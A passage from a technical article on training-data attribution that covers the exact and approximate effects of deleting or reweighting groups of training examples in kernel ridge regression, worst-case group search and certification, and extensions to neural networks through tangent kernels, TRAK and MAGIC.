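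When weights rise, the estimates of the change are too large rather than too small. Doubling the weight of both copies raises the prediction by 0.089, but the single effects add up to 0.114 and the influence functions to 0.16. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note the same tendency to overestimate when a group is added to the training data, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a quadratic term to the linear one and finds that only the linear term changes sign between removing and adding a group. Likewise, the second-order correction here is −0.128 both for deleting the two copies and for doubling them.

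A simple bound also follows from the formula. If no weight in the group rises and its leverages sum to less than 1, then

|change in f(x)| ≤ ‖c(x, T)‖ ‖r_T‖ / (1 − Σ h_i).

This holds because the eigenvalues of C_TT are nonnegative and sum to Σ h_i, so none can exceed that sum. In the duplicate example, the bound equals 0.8, exactly the size of the change. The ball from the previous section also applies to groups and gives 0.8 here too.

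### Effects that cancel

Deleting a group of points can also change a prediction less than deleting any one of them alone. If the earlier pair of inputs, with k(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, has labels 1 and 10 instead, the model predicts −0.85 at a test point with similarities 0.9 and 0.1 to the two inputs. Deleting x_1 raises this prediction by 1.52, and deleting x_2 raises it by 1.45. Deleting both raises it by only 0.85.

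This happens because the residual at x_1 changes sign when x_2 is deleted. While x_2 is present, its label of 10 pulls the prediction at x_1 above 1, so x_1 has a negative residual and pulls predictions down. Without x_2, the model predicts 0.67 at x_1 and the residual is positive. Deleting x_1 then lowers the prediction at the test point, which undoes part of the first change.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* calls this "cancellation" and the duplicate case "amplification". A sum of influence functions can't represent either. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard group estimate replaces the members' separate responses with a single average, which hides any structure within the group.

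### Groups under other losses

For other losses we need an estimate of the refit. Let ∇ℓ_i be the gradient of example i's loss at the original model and H the Hessian of the training objective, with H₋T and H₋ᵢ for the Hessians without the group and without example i. Three estimates of the change in the coefficients after deleting T are in common use:

- Influence functions: H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i
- Newton step: H₋T⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ_i
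- Rescaled influence functions: Σ H₋ᵢ⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

For squared error, the Newton step is the exact group formula, and the rescaled influence function is the sum of the examples' exact individual effects. In the duplicate example, the influence function gives −0.16, the Newton step −0.8 and the rescaled influence function −0.267. The Newton step needs a new inverse for each group. The other two estimates are additive, so an analyst can compute one number per example and sum them for any group.

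Koh and colleagues tested the influence function on logistic regression with five data sets. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. In most groups, the examples were chosen because they shared a feature value, lay close together or had similar gradients. The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects. For groups of examples written by the same crowdworker, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86.

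Influence functions are not guaranteed to rank groups well. Koh and colleagues constructed data in which the influence function and the Newton step have opposite signs for some groups. *Rescaled Influence Functions* suggests that the ranking is usually still good because, as with single points, similar leverages preserve the order.

That paper compared all three estimates using logistic regression on three data sets of images, one of emails and one of sound clips. The inputs were fixed features, mostly from pretrained networks. Groups ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training set and were chosen at random, by similarity, or from the examples with the largest estimated influence. The paper then retrained the model without each group and measured the changes in test predictions, test loss and the loss on the removed examples.

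The rescaled estimates were more accurate than the ordinary ones on every data set and every measure, and they were usually close to the Newton step. On images of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups wrongly, because how much they underestimated a group's effect depended on how the group was chosen. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound clips. The paper's test with mislabelled images removed only one image at a time, so it supports the correction for leverage but doesn't test whether effects add up.

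#### What the theorem covers

*Rescaled Influence Functions* also proves a bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step. The losses must be convex, and the other assumptions limit how much any example matters and how closely any two are linked. For squared error, we can write them in terms of c:

- every leverage is at most 1 − 1/R, and every |r_i|√h_i is at most q;
- for any two different examples, |c(x_i, x_j)| is at most a and |c(x_i, x_j) r_j| is at most s;
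- every |c(x, x_i)| is at most η.

If the group has m ≤ 1/(2aR) members, the two estimates of the change at x differ by at most

m² η (1 + 2R)(s + Rqa).

The factor m² reflects the number of pairs. The gap is small when examples are nearly unrelated, which is likely in high dimensions, according to the paper, because random vectors are close to orthogonal there. If the features are normally distributed and the sample is larger than the number of features d by a constant factor, the theorem covers groups of up to about n/√d examples, by the paper's informal calculation. The theorem is less useful for near-copies. In the duplicate example, a is 0.4 and R is 1.67, so the theorem covers groups of at most 0.75 examples and does not apply to deleting both.

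For kernel ridge regression, this bound also covers the refitted model, because the Newton step is exact. For logistic regression it does not, and one must add a bound on the Newton step's own error. Rubinstein and Hopkins derive such errors for groups in the setting from the previous section, now with both m and d much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the errors scale as follows:

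| Gap | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to refit | md/n² | (m² + md)/n² |
| Influence function to Newton step | (m^(3/2) d^(1/2) + m^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² | (m² + m^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² |
| Rescaled estimate to Newton step, at most | (md + m^(3/2) d^(1/2))/n² | (m² + md)/n² |

For random groups, dividing the second row by the first gives √(m/d) + √(d/m). The Newton step's advantage is therefore smallest when the group has about as many points as there are features. For the worst group, the advantage disappears once m is much larger than d, because both errors are then of order m²/n².

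The rescaled estimate is comparatively inaccurate for large random groups. Deleting a tenth of the data at random removes about a tenth of the curvature in every direction, and corrections for one example at a time miss most of that loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins compensate by multiplying the estimate by n/(n − m). In their tests on synthetic data and film reviews, this brought it close to the Newton step, while the ordinary and singly rescaled estimates were much less accurate. The synthetic data had 512 features and 65,536 examples, so √n was 256 and the correction worked outside the range that the theorem covers.

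### Searching for the most damaging group

An analyst may want to know the most that deleting any m examples could change a prediction. Checking every group is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that trying all groups of 10 from 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group.

Taking the examples with the largest single effects is quick but can miss the group with the largest combined effect. This happens when two more examples, x_3 and x_4, are added to the identical pair. Each has label 1, similarity 1 to itself and similarity 0 to every other training example. A test point has similarity 0.6 to the copies and 0.3 to each of the new examples. Deleting x_3 or x_4 lowers the prediction by 0.2, while deleting one copy lowers it by 0.08. Choosing the two largest single effects gives x_3 and x_4, and deleting both lowers the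 prediction by 0.4. Deleting the two copies lowers it by 0.48.

Refitting after each deletion doesn't help here. This adaptive greedy search deletes x_3 or x_4 first, then the other. It misses the worst pair because that pair doesn't contain the worst single example, and the search can't undo its first deletion. *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that both methods can fail in this way for linear regression. It also proves that the adaptive search finds the worst pair under cancellation if that pair contains the most influential single example. In its experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, the adaptive search found more damaging groups than one-pass selection at every group size.

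Another approach is to search with an estimate that includes interactions between points. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) does this for logistic regression on synthetic data. With groups of 10 to 30 per cent of the training set, it finds ones with higher estimated influence than greedy first-order selection does, especially when the groups are large. The quick methods can also fail on data that isn't contrived, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for such failures in natural settings where dropping a small fraction of the data changes a study's conclusion.

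#### An exact search with one feature

Konrad and Kuschnig solve the search exactly when the model has a single coefficient. The floor-area model, with k(x, x') = xx', is an example. Deleting a group T lowers its slope by

Σ_T x_i r_i / (λ + Σ_{i∉T} x_i²).

Both sums are easy to handle separately, but their ratio is not. The trick is to guess a value v and ask whether any group of m examples can lower the slope by more than v. Rearranging the inequality shows that a group does so exactly when

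Σ_T (x_i r_i + v x_i²) > v(λ + Σ x_i²),

where the last sum covers all the examples. The right-hand side is the same for every group, and the left-hand side is a sum of individual scores, so the best candidate is the m examples with the highest scores. We then replace v with the reduction which that group achieves, recompute the scores and repeat until the group stops changing. The final group is the worst of its size.

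The method took a median of three rounds in simulations. Finding the worst 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven trials of small loans to poor households. Deleting one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and 15 deletions were enough to reverse it in every trial. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible change but chose different observations. In the Mongolian trial, the most influential group of observations changed sharply at one group size, and greedy search chose less influential groups from that size on.

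The method applies to regressions with control variables only if one first adjusts for those variables and then keeps the adjustment fixed while deleting points. It also relies on the model having only one coefficient. But a kernel model usually has many features, and deleting a group of points changes the curvature in many directions at once.

### Certifying that no small group is enough

Even if the smallest group of examples found to reverse a conclusion when deleted has 110 members, deleting a different group of 20 might also reverse it. Ruling that out requires a bound on the effect of deleting any 20 examples. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found that this task is a serious computational bottleneck in regressions with three or more dimensions.

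Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made it practical for much larger regressions. Their argument splits the effect of deletion into the summed influence functions and a correction. Sorting the influences gives the exact maximum of the first part over all groups of size m. In our notation, the size of the correction is at most AB/(1 − L), where

A² = Σ c(x, x_i) c(x_i, x_j) c(x_j, x),

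B² = Σ r_i c(x_i, x_j) r_j,

L² = Σ c(x_i, x_j)²,

and each sum covers all pairs i and j in the group, including i = j. The bound requires L to be below 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins derive it for least squares without a penalty, but the same steps work for kernel ridge regression because the penalty enters only through c.

We still need the largest A, B and L over all groups. To get an upper bound on each, we pick the m partners that give each example its largest total, regardless of which partners we pick for the other examples, and then add up the m largest totals. The bound may exceed the true maximum, but computing it takes only sorting and addition once the table of c values is available.

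For the two copies alone, the influences contribute 0.16 and the correction 0.64, giving a bound of 0.8, which is exact. For the four-example data set, the bound on deleting any pair is 2.2, although deleting the worst pair moves the prediction by only 0.48. The bound is loose because it combines the largest A, which comes from the copies, with the largest B and L, which come from x_3 and x_4.

Such high leverages are unusual in large samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their upper and lower limits on the worst effect nearly coincide when the features are well-behaved and the labels come from a linear model with normally distributed noise. The result holds when n is much larger than d and the group size is below roughly the smaller of n/√d and n²/d². *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions on the data, least squares is robust to deleting any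 m examples when m is much smaller than n, even if d is comparable to n.

Real data gave mixed results. Rubinstein and Hopkins audited 14 regressions from three economic studies, looking for the smallest number of deletions that would reverse the sign of the main coefficient:

| Regression | Examples | Deletions known to be enough | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy and reported economic growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
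| Cash transfers, most fragile of six | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, most robust of six | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, most fragile of seven | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

The two numbers in the second row are equal, so the true minimum is exactly five. In the first row, it is between 29 and 110.

The growth regression has 209 dimensions, more than 200 of which are category indicators. Deleting every example in a category leaves its coefficient undetermined, and the basic bound becomes infinite. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore use a second algorithm that first adjusts for the categories and then considers how the deletions could be divided among them. In kernel ridge regression the penalty keeps every coefficient determined, but a small cluster of examples far from the rest causes a similar problem. If λ is small, deleting the whole cluster removes nearly all the information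 about the function there, and the certificate for groups of that size becomes very loose or fails.

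## Applying the method to neural networks through a tangent kernel

The formulas and bounds so far require a training problem with a single best solution, but a neural network's training problem usually has many. Near any one setting of its parameters, a network behaves almost like a linear model, which is a kernel model. An analyst can therefore replace the network with this linear model and compute the effect of reweighting an example. The result is accurate for the network only to the extent that the two models respond similarly to a change in the training data.

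### From a network to a kernel

A neural network computes an output f(x, θ) from an input x and a long list of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. Let θ₀ be some reference setting of the parameters, and let z be the gradient of the output at θ₀, which lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. For parameters close to θ₀,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + zᵀ(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is the network's linearisation. It is linear in the parameters but not in x, because z depends nonlinearly on x through the network.

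The linearised network is a linear model with feature vector z and coefficients θ − θ₀. Its kernel, called the tangent kernel, is the inner product of two gradients, k(x, x') = zᵀz'. Fitting the linearisation with squared error and the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² is kernel ridge regression with y_i − f(x_i, θ₀) in place of the label y_i. The reference output f(x, θ₀) doesn't depend on the training weights, so it cancels when we subtract the old prediction from the new one, and the change in the prediction is still δ r_i c(x, x_i) / (1 + δh_i).

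A network with two parameters, a and b, and output abx is small enough to check by hand. Training starts from a = b = 1 with λ = 1. The two training examples both have input 1, and their labels are 4 and 2. The gradient is (bx, ax), so the tangent kernel at the start is 2xx'. In this kernel model, the first example has a residual of 1.4 and a leverage of 0.4. Deleting it lowers the prediction at x = 1 by 1.4 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.93. Refitting the network without that example lowers the prediction by 1.04.

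Training the network on both examples gives a = b = 1.673. If we instead linearise the network at these values and keep the same penalty, the kernel is 5.6xx', the residual is 1.20 and the leverage is 0.459, so the formula gives a fall of 1.02.

| Model | Prediction with both examples | Without the first example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.80 | 1.75 | −1.04 |
| Linearised at the start | 2.60 | 1.67 | −0.93 |
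| Linearised after training | 2.80 | 1.78 | −1.02 |

The second linearisation reproduces the trained network's prediction exactly, but not the effect of the deletion. Even for a tiny change in training weight, the influence is 0.551 in the linearisation and 0.570 in the network. They differ because the network's gradients change as its parameters move. The full Hessian of the loss accounts for this with a term that multiplies the residuals by the second derivatives of the network's output. Linearising drops that term, which gives the Gauss-Newton approximation to the Hessian.

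### Gradients before or after training

The reference setting can be either the random initial parameters or the trained parameters. In theory, the tangent kernel of a sufficiently wide network barely changes during training, so the choice hardly matters. Bae and colleagues found that the error from linearising does shrink as a network gets wider. An advantage of the initial kernel is that it stays the same when we delete an example, because it doesn't depend on the training data.

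In practice, the initial kernel can be a very poor substitute. Kaplan and colleagues compared both kernels with their superconductor network on 16,414 compounds described only by chemical composition.

| Model | Mean error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Regression with the trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Regression with the initial kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

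The network's predictions average 17.5 K, so guessing 0 K for every compound would apparently have been more accurate than using the initial kernel. The trained kernel's error is within about 6 per cent of the network's on both measures. This is good evidence that the gradients after training contain most of what the network learned, although Kaplan and colleagues don't say whether they measured these errors on compounds held out from training.

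However, the trained kernel's gradients depend on every training example, including the one we want to delete. A network retrained without that example would learn a somewhat different kernel, but the reweighting formula does not account for this change because it holds the kernel fixed. Kaplan and colleagues report no retraining test that would show how much this matters.

Their kernel suggests that leverage is low for most compounds. They use the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which is also the sum of the leverages, to count the directions that the kernel effectively uses. In a kernel computed for 10,000 compounds, fewer than ten eigenvalues are above a million. If λ is large enough to suppress the rest, the average leverage is below 0.001, and the first-order estimate would be accurate for a typical compound in the kernel model.

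The map of materials that Kaplan and colleagues draw from the kernel places compounds so that the distances between them approximate the distances between their gradients. To rank a compound's neighbours, they use the normalised distance described earlier. Like the cosine normalisation, this distance measures similarity but does not bound the effect of reweighting, because it includes neither the residual nor the leverage. Even compounds at almost zero normalised distance from a well-known copper-based superconductor differ from one another by around 20 K in transition temperature.

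The normalisation also partly hides the length of the gradients, which is informative. Kaplan and colleagues show that k(x, x) measures how much the prediction at x varies when the parameters change slightly at random. Along one slice of their map, k(x, x) rises at the boundaries between families of compounds. The crude upper bound from the first section grows with √k(x, x), so it also rises there.

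### Solving for coefficients instead of parameters

The usual influence estimate for a network requires solving a linear system with one unknown per parameter, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of parameters. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, solve for the kernel model's coefficients instead. They write the refitted parameters as the old ones plus a weighted sum of training gradients, Σ Δα_i z_i, where Δα_i is the change in coefficient i. They prove that this gives the same refitted model if the loss is convex in the network's output, the penalty is positive and the training gradients are linearly independent.

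Deleting an example sets its coefficient to zero, so Δα_i = −α_i for every deleted example, and only the remaining coefficients are unknown. The derivation is short for squared error with a fixed λ. Let T be the deleted examples and R the remaining ones. Each remaining residual equals λ times its coefficient both before and after the refit, so λΔα_R equals minus the change in the predictions at R. That change is K_RR Δα_R − K_RT α_T, which gives

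(K_RR + λI) Δα_R = K_RT α_T.

In the two-point example with λ = 0.5, deleting x_1 gives 1.5 Δα_2 = 0.5 × 0.75, so Δα_2 = 0.25. The prediction at x changes by 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.525, as before. For other losses the same approach gives a Newton step. (Sun and Valaee average the loss, so in their version a deletion also weakens the penalty, which adds further terms.)

The dual form's system has one equation per remaining example, or ten per example for a network with ten outputs. It shrinks as the deleted group grows, so the dual form suits large groups. The group formula from the previous section is better suited to small groups because it has one equation per deleted example, though it also needs an inverse from the original fit. The dual form needs the whole table of tangent kernel values, but an analyst can reuse it for any deletion by selecting the relevant rows and columns.

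Sun and Valaee tested the method on two linearised networks. The first had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. It had about 2.9 million parameters, compared with 20,000 coefficients in the dual form. The second was a convolutional network trained on 2,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Sun and Valaee deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the images and compared the estimated parameters with those from retraining. Solving for the dual coefficients was generally faster than solving for the parameters and about as accurate.

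The method also works for infinitely wide networks, which have infinitely many parameters but whose tangent kernels can sometimes be computed from a formula. For two such networks, Sun and Valaee deleted half the training data and found that the estimated changes in outputs and losses at ten test images were close to the true changes.

Storage is the main practical limit. The table for 2,000 digit images has 400 million entries. For all 60,000 images in the standard training set, it would have 360 billion and need about 1.4 terabytes in single precision.

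A more basic limit is that the network has to stay close to its linearisation throughout training. A large λ helps by keeping the parameters near their starting values. Sun and Valaee trained a network to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s with several values of λ. With larger values, the network followed its linearisation more closely and the estimates matched retraining better, but the network classified test images less accurately. A λ large enough to make the estimates reliable may therefore make the network too inaccurate to be useful.

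### TRAK

TRAK ("Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel") is the method that corrected for shared gradient directions in the music experiments. It uses the tangent kernel after training, called the "after kernel", without storing a table of its values. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed it mainly for classifiers. It relies on three approximations.

The method is first applied to the network's output, defined as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The usual classification loss is the logistic loss of this output, even when there are many classes. Linearising the output at the trained parameters therefore turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters.

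These gradients have one entry per parameter, so Park and colleagues shorten them by random projection, multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix to get a vector φ with only k entries. If k is large enough, inner products between the short vectors are close to those between the original gradients, up to a common scale.

The last approximation is a leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which takes one Newton step instead of refitting. It has the familiar denominator of one minus the leverage. Park and colleagues found that this denominator and the weights for the curvature of the loss made little difference, so they dropped both. The resulting score of training example i for a test example is

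(1 − p_i) φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i,

where φ belongs to the test example and Φ stacks the short vectors of all the training examples. The factor 1 − p_i plays the role of the residual, and the rest is c for the projected kernel with no penalty. Published TRAK therefore estimates influence rather than the full effect of deletion. The leverages in the projected model sum to k, so for a typical example the missing denominator matters little when k is much smaller than the number of examples.

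TRAK also averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues compared its predictions with the outputs of networks retrained on random halves of the data. TRAK ranked those outputs much better than ordinary influence estimates did. It did about as well as a method that learns its scores from thousands of retrained networks, while using less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

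### How much each approximation costs

Success at ranking doesn't show that the scores have the right size. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, work out how much error each approximation adds. They analyse networks and data sets that are both large, but with fewer parameters than training examples. Let n be the number of examples, d the number of parameters and B the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be much greater than 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, deleting an example changes the model's output by

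- B²/n at the deleted example itself;
- B/n at most, at a test point unrelated to the training data.

The leave-one-out formula adds an error about √n times smaller than these amounts, so the error is negligible in large samples. Tong and colleagues analyse the version with the denominator, but under their assumptions the leverages tend to zero as n grows, so omitting the denominator should also have a negligible effect.

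Linearisation is far less accurate. Its error at the deleted example is of order B²/n, the same as the effect itself, so the relative error doesn't shrink with more data. Such an error can come from dropping the second derivatives of the output. In the two-parameter network, this changes the Hessian by a fixed proportion, which changes the estimated influence.

Random projection shrinks the scores unevenly. It multiplies an example's effect on itself by about k/d, but the limit on its effect at an unrelated point by √(k/d). The difference between them disappears unless k is much larger than d/B². With a million parameters and B² = 100, k would have to be well above 10,000.

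Tong and colleagues simulated this using a three-class model with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of examples' effects on themselves by the 95th percentile of effects on unrelated points. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are clearly separated.

| Estimate | Effect on itself, low end | Effect on unrelated points, high end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual refitting | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
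| Linearised | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearising inflates these effects by 60 to 80 per cent but largely preserves the separation. Projecting to 50 dimensions or fewer loses the separation. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can tell highly influential examples from unimportant ones, but that its exact ranking can differ a lot from the true one. TRAK is therefore suitable for finding a few suspicious examples, but not for determining how far a prediction could move.

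Averaging over several networks helps only partly. If we average the full scores from m networks with independent projections, mk rather than k must be much larger than d/B². But TRAK averages the factor 1 − p_i and the kernel factor separately, then multiplies the averages. This introduces an error equal to the covariance between the two factors, and using more networks generally doesn't remove it.

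The requirement that d is less than n is a serious restriction. Sun and Valaee's digit network has more than a thousand parameters per image. For networks with more parameters than examples, Tong and colleagues outline a version with a penalty. They expect projection to have the same effect there, but leave a complete theory to future work. On CIFAR-10, the set of photographs used in several earlier tests, they similarly found that linearisation distorts the sizes but keeps much of the ranking, and that projection to few dimensions damages the ranking.

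### The objection from retraining

The main objection to using influence functions on networks is that they often fail to predict what happens when someone deletes an example and trains again. Earlier tests had led some researchers to call them "fragile". Bae and colleagues divide the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the trained network.
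- Most estimates add a damping term so that the Hessian is invertible, and this acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training would change the network even if nobody deleted anything.
- The estimate is linear in the weight change and in the parameters.
- Software solves the linear system only approximately.

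They measured each part for a range of networks, including small image classifiers and a two-layer language model. Linearisation and approximate solving contributed least, usually by a factor of at least ten. They attribute the other three parts to the difference, noted earlier, between what retraining measures and what influence functions estimate, and do not consider them errors.

Bae and colleagues define that second question precisely. For squared error it has a simple form. Let θ_s be the trained parameters and f_s the trained network. We replace every label with the trained network's own prediction, add the change in weight for example i with its true label, and penalise movement away from θ_s:

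Σ (f(x_j, θ) − f_s(x_j))² + δ(y_i − f(x_i, θ))² + λ‖θ − θ_s‖².

The minimum shows how the network would respond to the reweighting if it otherwise kept its predictions and parameters close to what they are. For the linearised network, setting the gradient to zero gives

(M + δ z_i z_iᵀ)(θ − θ_s) = δ r_i z_i,

which is the equation behind the exact formula for kernel ridge regression. With the damping term as λ, that formula therefore gives the exact answer to this question for the linearised network, whether or not training had converged.

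The alternative question also removes the error in the Gauss-Newton approximation for small weight changes. All the labels now match the network's predictions, so the residuals that multiply the second derivatives are zero. This helps explain why Bae and colleagues measured small linearisation errors, while the theory of Tong and colleagues, which compares the linearised model with actual refitting, gives large ones.

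The next table shows how well influence estimates correlate with the actual change in test loss from deleting one handwritten digit. The last column uses the alternative question instead of retraining.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | Alternative question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
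| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only 20 deletions, so values as large as 0.4 in either direction could arise by chance. The contrast with the last column is too large to be due to chance. The agreement is weaker for LeNet when measured by rank correlation, at 0.52.

Whether the alternative question is good enough depends on the purpose. Bae and colleagues argue, with supporting evidence, that finding mislabelled or influential examples doesn't require predicting the outcome of retraining. But if someone wants to know what the network would have predicted had a record never been in the data, the alternative question rules out by assumption much of what could differ.

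### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows that a first-order estimate can predict the results of retraining very well if it uses the right derivative. The method fixes everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that the final network is a function of the weights given to the training examples. It then differentiates that function directly. The algorithm works backwards from the final output through every training step and adds up how the weights of the examples in each step affected the output. It requires no kernel, Hessian or assumption that training converged.

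Researchers tested the method by repeatedly deleting a random 1 per cent of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing predicted with actual test losses. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Earlier estimates therefore did poorly on networks mainly because their formulas use only the end of training, rather than because they are linear approximations.

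MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. It therefore needs less computation than TRAK for one prediction but much more for thousands. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimate then ignores what the network learned from the data in those steps. Because the estimate is linear, it becomes less accurate as the deleted share grows towards 20 per cent, and it doesn't give an upper bound at any share.

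### Allowing for randomness

An analysis that fixes the random choices made in training applies to one particular network. Retraining without fixing them produces a different network, even from identical data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore study how deleting an example changes the distribution of networks that training could produce.

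In their view, leave-one-out tests on networks are noisy rather than invalid. Deleting one example from a large data set shifts the distribution of predictions only slightly, while two training runs on the same data can differ considerably. Suppose the shift in the average prediction is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. We would need about 80,000 training runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error. A test that compares a handful of runs would find almost no correlation between the estimated and measured shifts, even if the estimates were perfect.

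A training point can also affect how much predictions vary between runs without affecting their average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that deleting one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while deleting another made the predictions vary much more between runs. A bound on the average prediction would not capture the second point's effect.

If training runs long enough with suitably shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, the derivative through training provably converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, but it assumes, among other things, that the gradient of the example's own loss has no component in those flat directions at the minimum. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to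 about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions barely affected the predictions. Influence functions may therefore be a reasonable substitute for MAGIC when training has converged, but most large models aren't trained to convergence.

### From the kernel model to the network

Kaplan and colleagues found that a network and its trained kernel make closely matching predictions when the full training set is used. Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) prove in *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* that such a match doesn't guarantee agreement about the value of individual examples. They study Data Shapley, which values an example by how much adding it to a subset of the other examples improves performance, averaged over subsets of every size. Computing it by repeatedly training a network takes a huge amount of computation, so existing methods use kernel regression with a tangent kernel. Shin and colleagues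 approximate the kernel to save more time.

They construct cases in which rebuilding the kernel matrix from a random sample of its columns, a common approximation, very probably preserves the full model's predictions exactly. Yet for about n^(1/3) of the n examples, the error in the Data Shapley value stays a fixed proportion of the value as n grows.

Single deletions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two training examples have label 1, a test input has similarity 1 to both, and λ = 0.5. If every entry of the training kernel is 1, both coefficients are 0.4 and the prediction is 0.8. If the diagonal entries are 2 and the others are 0, the coefficients and the prediction are the same. But deleting one example lowers the prediction by 0.13 with the first kernel and by 0.4 with the second, because the two examples are identical under the first kernel and unrelated under the second.

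It is more useful to know that the kernels themselves are close. Shin and colleagues prove that the error in any example's Data Shapley value is at most a constant times (1 + log n)/n times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two kernel tables. In their experiments, an approximation that kept the largest eigenvalues gave values close to the full kernel's and selected data up to 22 times as fast. However, the bound compares two kernel models whose kernels stay fixed as examples are added or removed, so it doesn't cover a network that learns a new kernel each time it trains.

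For a network, we can split the change in a prediction into parts. Let F and F' be the network's predictions at x before and after the reweighting, and f and f' those of the kernel model. Then

|F' − F| ≤ |f' − f| + |F − f| + |F' − f'|.

The earlier sections bound the first term on the right. The second is easy to measure, and it is zero if we linearise at the trained parameters and training has reached a minimum of the penalised loss. The third is the gap between the two models after reweighting, and measuring it would require the retraining the method is meant to avoid.

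In the two-parameter network linearised at the start, the three terms are 0.93, 0.20 and 0.09. Their sum, 1.22, exceeds the true change of 1.04, but the first term alone does not. The ball from the section on other losses can't limit the third term, because its proof needs a convex objective. Tong and colleagues prove a limit on the linearisation error, but its constant is unspecified and the limit is of the same order of magnitude as the effect itself. A bound on the kernel model gives a bound on the network only when combined with a separate limit on the linearisation error. Without one, the bound still holds for the kernel model but is only an estimate for the network.

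## Testing a bound and reading what it guarantees

A proven bound can still fail in practice if the code has a bug or the refit breaks one of the proof's assumptions. Refitting a few dozen models will usually expose either problem. Even when the bound holds, it is easy to mistake a limit on how far a prediction can move for a stronger claim.

### A checking procedure

1. Refit the model with every weight left at 1. The predictions should not move. If they do, the movement shows how much noise the solver adds to every later comparison.
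2. Sort the training examples by leverage and choose about twenty from across the range, including the highest.
3. Refit with each chosen example's weight at 0, 0.5, 2 and 10, keeping the kernel, λ and the preprocessing fixed. Record the predictions at several inputs, including the reweighted example itself.
4. Plot each actual change against the predicted one. Then divide the size of each actual change by its bound and report the largest ratio.

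Randomly chosen examples would make a weak test, because most examples in a large data set have low leverage. If a programmer forgets the denominator 1 + δh_i, the predicted effect of a deletion is wrong by 1 per cent at a leverage of 0.01 and by a factor of 2.7 at a leverage of 0.625.

For kernel ridge regression, the exact formula should put every point on the diagonal of the plot. For a bound, no ratio should exceed 1 by more than rounding error. A single larger ratio proves that something is wrong, so the test should use the worst ratio rather than the average. A very small ratio only means that the bound is loose. For instance, deleting x_2 from the two-point example causes a change 3 per cent as large as the crude bound from the first section.

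Eighty refits can't show that a bound holds for every example. They test the code, and the proof has to cover the rest.

### How broken assumptions show up

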